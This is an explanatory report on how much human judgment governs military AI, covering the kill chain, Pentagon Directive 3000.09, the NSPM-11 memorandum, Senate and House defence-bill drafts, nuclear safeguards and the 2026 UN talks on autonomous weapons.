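# Human judgment over military AI and the pace of frontier AI development

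## What does it mean for a human to decide when AI is used in war?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, suggest targets, plan attacks and guide weapons. Governments that do so usually promise that a human will stay in charge of the use of force, and the companies that build the most capable AI make similar promises. Such a promise can mean that a person approves each attack, that a person can stop an attack under way, or only that someone will be held accountable afterwards. The debate began with weapons that pick their own targets. It now extends to general-purpose software that helps militaries decide whom to attack and that improves every few months.

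The newest military AI runs on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time. Most are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read reports, write code and carry out long tasks as "agents". The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Their dealings with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) depend partly on contract terms. For instance, an any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits.

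Much of the military's use of AI is office work. Over 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch, according to Fudan University's summary of a department statement. The department has written rules for AI-assisted programming (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*) and is trying out AI for handling classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Other uses are much closer to the fighting. US forces used a range of AI tools to sort data during the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command already has the Maven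 Smart System, Palantir's digital map and targeting platform, and that the Pentagon wants it at the centre of its effort to link sensors to weapons.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has been shelling a town from farmland, and a brigade across the front line wants to destroy it. The steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result are called the kill chain. Militaries divide it differently, but six steps are enough here.

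| Step | What a person might do | What an AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts watch drone video and listen to intercepted radio | Software scans every feed at once and flags truck-sized objects |
| Identify | An analyst compares the image with reference photographs and rules out a grain truck | A classifier labels the object a launcher and attaches a confidence score |
| Prioritise | Staff officers argue over which of forty candidates matters most | A language model reads the day's reports and ranks the launcher third, with reasons |
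| Approve | A commander and a legal adviser weigh who lives nearby, then say yes or no | Software drafts the estimate of civilian harm, or releases the attack under a rule the commander set earlier |
| Engage | A crew aims a missile or steers a drone into the truck | A munition searches the field and dives on the first match |
| Assess | An analyst studies footage of the wreck | A model compares images from before and after, and proposes a second strike |

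AI is easiest to justify in the first rows. US Central Command had too few analysts to process the information it collected. "We oftentimes were leaving a lot of information on the floor," said Joseph Votel, who led the command from 2016 to 2019, in an article by Jeff Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose. But an early mistake can carry through to later steps. Errors in choosing and validating targets can kill many civilians and backfire strategically, which is why the Pentagon has a long manual on the subject, described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016).

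Human control of this strike can mean four different things. Human approval, often called having a "human in the loop", means that a person must say yes to this particular attack before it goes ahead. Human override ("human on the loop") means that a person can stop or change what the system is doing, but the system proceeds if nobody acts. If the brigade's software attacks after fifteen seconds unless an officer presses a button, the officer has an override but has not approved the attack. Human responsibility means that a named person answers for the result, whether or not that person approved the attack. Human judgment is a person's informed decision about whether, when and how to use force.

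A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. A captain who taps "yes" on sixty targets in an hour, with a photograph and a score for each, has approved every one but can exercise little judgment at a minute per target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong, weakens that judgment further. US forces struck at a similar pace in the Iran campaign, hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours according to Bloomberg Government, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure does not prove that anyone rushed, because staffs work in parallel and may have studied many of the targets long before.

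A person can also exercise judgment without approving each attack. A colonel might send a munition to search a stretch of farmland for enemy launchers for thirty minutes, after checking that the villagers have left and that only enemy vehicles use the tracks. She never approves the attack on a particular launcher, but she has made an informed decision about the use of force. If she signed the same order without knowing that the munition confuses launchers with grain trucks, she would be just as responsible but would not have exercised that judgment.

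Official language mixes these meanings. In the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, President Trump wrote that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable". That sentence concerns duties about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and the public text does not require a person to approve each attack. The memorandum does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to override. Senator Mark Kelly added a related provision to the annual defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes it both as securing human responsibility and as keeping human authority over lethal force, although a commander can be responsible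 for an attack without having exercised authority over it.

### Weapons, and software that is not a weapon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, gave Schogol the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The 2012 version said "human operator", as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported at the time, but the change matters little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

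An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is still an autonomous weapon, but it is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may track targets, time its own firing and home in by itself, as long as the operator chooses the targets. A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as a given formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model. In the imagined strike, a semi-autonomous weapon could carry out an order to hit "those three launchers behind the barn", but an order to hit "any launcher in this field" would need an autonomous one.

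The Pentagon forbids none of the three. It requires all of them to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many autonomous weapons also need an extra senior review. It has never specified what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting.

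Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how its crew uses it as well as on its hardware. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security observed that, in practice, crews therefore use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

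Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or plans for people who then decide. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", and a language model that ranks targets does not engage them itself. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon do not cover such a model, because a person decides whether to act on its output.

Its influence can still be large. If the model ranks 400 candidates and the staff has time to examine twenty, the ranking determines which 380 no human will look at that day. The commander can strike a bad entry off the list, but will find it much harder to notice that a more urgent target is at number 250, or that the launcher rose to third place because of a mistranslated radio message. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and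 Planning* that planners used to ask software how to hit a chosen target and now ask it which targets to choose. He added that a human planning staff includes people with many kinds of expertise who check one another, whereas how an AI arrives at a plan is almost impossible to follow.

Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which set off an argument about the definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions remotely. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a program called Delta merges feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic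 sensors into one picture. They think the lethal decision will increasingly lie with the software that directs the drones.

Just Security's analysis supports keeping the Pentagon's categories and clarifying their boundaries. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected a specific group, but it no longer exists as a group, and the directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The analysis also calls for clarity about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

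Both proposals have merit, but the CSIS definition does not cover the ranking model. It keeps the phrase about acting without further human intervention, so it excludes a list that a commander approves or rejects. Elsewhere in the paper, Bondar and Mande write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than the definition they propose. Text from the House Armed Services Committee comes closer to addressing the problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would have the Pentagon set rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, so it would cover the list whether or not anyone calls it a weapon.

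### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners favour another standard, meaningful human control, under which human involvement must be informed and effective, not just formal. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required of engineers or commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, tried to develop the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

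Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether it does so depends partly on how it would behave in other circumstances. It should register any children standing by the launcher, and the attack should then change, but it should not report children who aren't there. A good record is therefore not enough. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background. A launcher detector that had learned to recognise camouflage nets instead of launchers would have the same defect.

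The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must understand both. The condition fails if the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the machine, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

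Neither condition requires a human to approve every attack. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, think a person must make a decision close to the time of each one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue instead that a commander can keep control at a distance by planning carefully and limiting how the weapon is used, though they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore guilty.

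A guided missile does fairly well on both tracking and tracing. The crew sees the launcher, selects it and fires. The Pentagon counts even "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The crew's reasons for firing usually still hold when the missile lands a short time later. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher after the crew fires, a missile that nobody can redirect will not respond to it, so tracking has a brief gap. Tracing is straightforward if the crew has trained on the weapon and knows how its seeker behaves.

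Human control over a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, depends heavily on how people use it. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s. A radar signal is a reasonable proxy for a commander's reason to attack, but a munition that homes on the signal cannot respond to an ambulance parked next to the antenna. Whether the attack tracks the commander's reasons then depends on the place and time the commander chose, and whether it can be traced to the commander depends on whether the commander knew what the munition could not distinguish. Even the basic facts can be disputed. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that the drone had attacked retreating forces there autonomously,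 as Just Security recounts.

The AI-made target list is the hardest case, because a person may approve every strike on it and no autonomous weapon need be involved. The list passes the tracking test if a launcher ranks third because it is shelling the town, which is the commander's reason for striking it, but fails if the launcher ranks third because many reports happen to mention it. A staff could check this by changing one fact in the reports, so that the vehicle identified as a launcher is a farm cooperative's truck, and seeing whether it drops down the list. Tracing is also difficult, because the developer's engineers may know how the model fails but not how the brigade uses it, while the commander who signs off may know how it is used but not how it fails. Tracing therefore requires an officer who has seen the results of such tests and is accountable for the list.

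## What do United States rules require of the human?

Under Directive 3000.09, US forces may, with the right approvals, field a munition that searches farmland and dives on any rocket launcher it finds. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Most of its rules apply before any fighting starts and cover how the armed services must design and test such a weapon, which officials must approve it, and what its crew must understand.

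Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, when a ten-year review was due. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flow chart and an advisory group, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also found no radical change and called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

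### From design to the battlefield

The central rule of the Department of Defense directive is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". More specific duties give this rule some content. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. For example, a munition sent to search one field for thirty minutes may not move on to the next village or keep searching into the evening. The controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

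The services must test both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. They must check hardware and software, run trials in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If a weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The farmland munition would need this if the enemy began hiding launchers under hay. After later changes, the services must test again to make sure that an update has not damaged a critical safety feature.

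These rules allow for some error. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Most offensive autonomous weapons also need unanimous approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

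Before formal development, the officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon's targeting method accounts for risks to other people and things nearby, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the service must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls and the crew's training together allow appropriate human judgment, and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour fast enough. The service also needs a full legal review and a way to detect changes in the battlefield, the incoming data or the weapon's use. A working group of policy, legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff officials supports the reviewers.

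Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of rules that weapons developers should already be following. He also stresses that they begin late and don't cover the research, prototyping and early experiments that come before formal development.

A service needs new approval if it changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. Using the farmland munition in a city would surely require new approval. Updating its image-recognition software might or might not, because the directive does not define a substantial change.

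Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though not the testing or the judgment rule:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they fire at equipment, not people, to defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The same goes for weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles.
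- Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt, such as a device that stalls a truck's engine with radio waves.

Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside these categories. For example, the crew of a drone cleared only as a semi-autonomous weapon may not let it choose its own targets without that approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the judgment rule or the testing duties, so a weapon fielded under a waiver would still have to satisfy both.

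The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. If an AI agent breaks into an air-defence network, chooses which computers to disable and disables them, the law of war still binds the people who launched it, but none of the directive's rules on design, testing or approval apply. A missile that chose which of the same network's radars to destroy would need both senior reviews, and the directive gives no reason for the difference.

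Outsiders have little way to check how strictly officials apply the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's October 2026 report, which described Pentagon AI projects that do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Congress is entitled to know more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), recent defence acts require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

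### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that its drafters left it out on purpose. He takes appropriate human judgment to mean that someone makes an informed decision before force is used and is accountable for it. The Congressional Research Service similarly reads the rule as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

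Horowitz's clearest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic and it engages them by itself. Nobody approves the individual shots, but a commander has authorised its use and an operator has judged that automatic mode is needed.

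Horowitz also considers weapons in which the human decision is further from the attack. A future air-to-air missile might use a vision algorithm to search for its own target after launch, in airspace where jamming prevents anyone from recalling it. The human judgment would lie in the commander's authorisation and the pilot's decision to fire, as it does with today's radar-guided missiles. A later generation of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones, might be ordered to hunt enemy bombers and launch missiles at each one it identified. The judgment would come from the commander who sent the aircraft on the mission. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because the ground is cluttered and the targets are varied. He expects it to need close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially.

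A human makes a real decision in using each of these weapons, but calling it "judgment" stretches the word a long way. The Phalanx operator can see that the ship is under attack, while the commander of the bomber-hunting jet decides before anyone knows which aircraft it will meet. Her decision is informed only if she knows how reliably the software distinguishes bombers from airliners and under what conditions it fails. The directive requires reviewers to verify that commanders have the training to understand a weapon's limitations. It is much stricter about what a commander must understand than about how close to the attack she must decide.

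The rules on override are less clear. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Horowitz presents his missile as compatible with the policy, although no one can override it after launch. A built-in limit on where and how long the missile searches might satisfy the principle, but the directive does not settle whether it does.

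The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz, this is because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons have. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the phrase to demand human approval of every strike, but it has less force against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose two conditions do not require such approval.

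Officials still describe the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an unnamed defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

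Horowitz attributes the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In the broader sense, a human is always in the loop, because a person authorises the operation and sends forces into the field. In the narrower sense, a human is in the loop only if a person approves each individual shot, which may not happen. The official's statement to NOTUS is defensible only in the broader sense, but most readers will take it in the narrower one and conclude that a person approves every strike. US crews may approve nearly every strike in practice, but commanders could end that practice without changing the directive.

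The confusion also causes problems inside the Pentagon, where Horowitz found that many people believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. He thinks such myths slow down useful projects. He would stop using the language of loops and speak of human responsibility for the use of force. That would be more accurate, but the brigade's example showed that responsibility is also the easiest of the four meanings to satisfy.

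### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, sets terms for AI vendors and orders an update to the directive. The 90 days it gave Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth for the update ended on 3 September 2026, and the memorandum requires a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making sure that AI is reliable and controllable. The public text doesn't mention the rule on appropriate human judgment, so the order neither protects nor removes it.

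Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He stressed that if an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might restrict their bases or close its airspace to them. An adversary, he argued, could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied that danger and what it was doing about bad targeting recommendations from decision-support software, and he requested answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

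Gallego's letter warned about what a rushed update might do. He wrote it before any new text existed, so it is not evidence of what the Pentagon planned. The scenario is still plausible, because the directive already requires tests against an adversary who adapts, and a service in a hurry would be most tempted to shorten those tests.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that his office had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. The directive's structure supports the first claim. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive's categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A smarter seeker therefore doesn't make the definitions obsolete. But Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any AI policy would be outdated within six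 months.

Horowitz has the stronger argument on weapons. The larger gaps are the systems the directive excludes, such as language models that rank targets and cyber agents that select their own targets, and an update would do the most good there.

A search through early December 2026 found no revised directive. *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August, three weeks before the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it. The law on notifying Congress would not help outsiders find out which, because the notice goes to the defence committees. The 2023 version therefore remains the latest public statement of the policy.

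### What the Senate's defence bill would add

A directive is also easy to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to the armed services committees that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. It wanted Congress to fix both problems in the annual defence bill.

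The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, puts more of the conditions on autonomous weapons into law. It also endorses these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the language to a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also includes much of Senator Kelly's proposal on "ultimate human responsibility".

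| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Keeps the phrase and applies it to planning attacks with AI |
| Stopping a weapon | Operators can switch functions on and off; a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or ask | Operators can supervise and intervene or terminate; a fail-safe enables manual control |
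| Records | Relevant staff can audit the technology | The system keeps the data and logic behind its target selection |
| Accidents | The services monitor weapons and retest after changes | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No separate rule | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate |
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon, which must then notify Congress | Congress, by passing another law |

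The judgment provision could matter most for software that is not a weapon. According to NOTUS, the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporated appropriate levels of human judgment. That would cover the model that ranks 400 targets for a commander. But NOTUS observed that the draft does not describe what the judgment would look like. The draft lists features that a machine must have but does not specify how long a person must look at a target, or what she must know about the ranking, before her approval counts.

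The provision on intervention goes further than present policy. If it means that an operator must be able to stop a weapon in flight, it would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can call back. If a timer or a geographic limit counts as a method of termination, the provision could still allow the missile. The difference matters a great deal in practice because the military most wants autonomy for places where communications fail.

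The incident repository would fill a gap, because tests before fielding can't reproduce everything that happens in war, and units can learn from each other's near misses only if someone records them. NOTUS reported that the Pentagon would also have to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking weapons in realistic conditions, but Liang points out that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The requirement would add little if the office lacked the staff to carry it out.

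The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, telling it to update the directive itself while considering many of the same issues. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Barrett, 2026), a floor amendment from a Michigan Republican, would have gone further by prohibiting the use of AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment". But the amendment took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon might have been able to narrow the prohibition by changing the directive's definition.

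None of this was law at the start of December 2026. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that Congress was still weighing additions to the annual defence bill on 3 December. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, and the Senate draft proposed a similar command for robotics. Vincent obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November that instructed staff to confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already had if no legislation came. The command could therefore take shape before Congress settles the rules for the weapons the command will buy.

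### Nuclear weapons

The United States is reluctant to promise a human in the loop, except for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense, because the weapons are so destructive and it needs to be clear that such decisions belong at the highest level.

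NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 memorandum on AI that it replaced, and its associated guidance, so any nuclear safeguard that rested only on those documents has lost its basis. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues that may cover nuclear weapons.

Judging by its text, NSPM-11 leaves the 2022 commitment in place, because it does not name the posture review among the documents it cancels. The commitment also predates the rescinded memorandum and did not depend on it. This does not confirm that the Trump administration still follows the commitment, since a posture review states one administration's policy and a later administration can replace it. The Department of War's August 2026 list also included a classified May 2023 directive on nuclear command, control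 and communications. The directive's contents are secret, so the list does not show what it requires of a human.

The Senate draft would write part of the 2022 commitment into law, so that a president could not cancel it with a memorandum. It prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The 2022 commitment is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing the president. Suppose an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile and sent the warning straight to the president, who then ordered a strike. This would satisfy the Senate draft, because a human made the launch decision, but not the posture review, which requires a human in the loop before the warning reaches the president. The draft also leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate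 bill on 2 June.

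## What have other states and international bodies agreed?

No treaty specifies how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict applies to these weapons as it does to any other. In September 2026, after twelve years of talks, states agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

### What the law of armed conflict already demands

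The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people and states. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main rules on attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, includes many of the same duties.

The rule of distinction lets the brigade attack the rocket launcher but not the farmers around it, and prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality bars the commander from striking if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must also cancel or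 suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

These rules require human judgment but don't specify how close to the attack a person must exercise it. Suppose the colonel's munition has been searching the field for ten minutes when a bus full of villagers drives in. If nobody can recall the munition, a government lawyer could argue that the colonel took every feasible precaution before launch. Another lawyer could answer that choosing a weapon nobody can recall was a failure of precaution. Who is right depends on what other weapons she had and how likely a bus was to enter the field.

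States disagree about whether existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that there were no convincing arguments for extra restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at the November conference maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

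### The text that states agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process from informal expert meetings in 2014 to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties created in 2016. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft provisions without first settling whether they were writing a treaty.

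Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, led it through 30 days of formal meetings on a draft that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects lawful. It said that states should do this by several means:

- A human should assess the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command.
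- Commanders should limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning in the field.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

None of this requires human approval of each attack. The last item does not require an override either, because a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy it. Horowitz's air-to-air missile, which nobody can recall after launch, could therefore comply.

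The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". SIPRI records that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal".

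Before the adoption, In den Bosch said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose for which engineers designed it. He also distinguished, much as the US directive does, between a group of targets picked out by the attack's planners and a class of targets within which the machine chooses. In his reading, a weapon that chooses within a class meets the definition.

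The definition may also cover more than the munition. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the looser final wording could cover any sensor or analysis program that might feed data to an autonomous weapon. Such software might then need a legal review under Article 36. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. Under either reading, the definition does not cover a target list that a commander must approve.

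The final report's text on the human role is weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. France's delegate added that the report lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The report still requires that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, according to In den Bosch. But the deleted terms would have told a staff officer what to test to see whether a munition meets that requirement.

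Delegates also disagreed about what they had accepted. The US delegation praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that those words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Italy said a person can exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, the agreed text is close to the American position that a person can exercise judgment well before the attack.

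### How the Review Conference ended

Human Rights Watch reported that by September 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count midway through the November conference, although JURIST describes that figure as including states merely open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. India preferred further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye did not want the experts' work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

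Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a majority-backed proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Overnight on Friday, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

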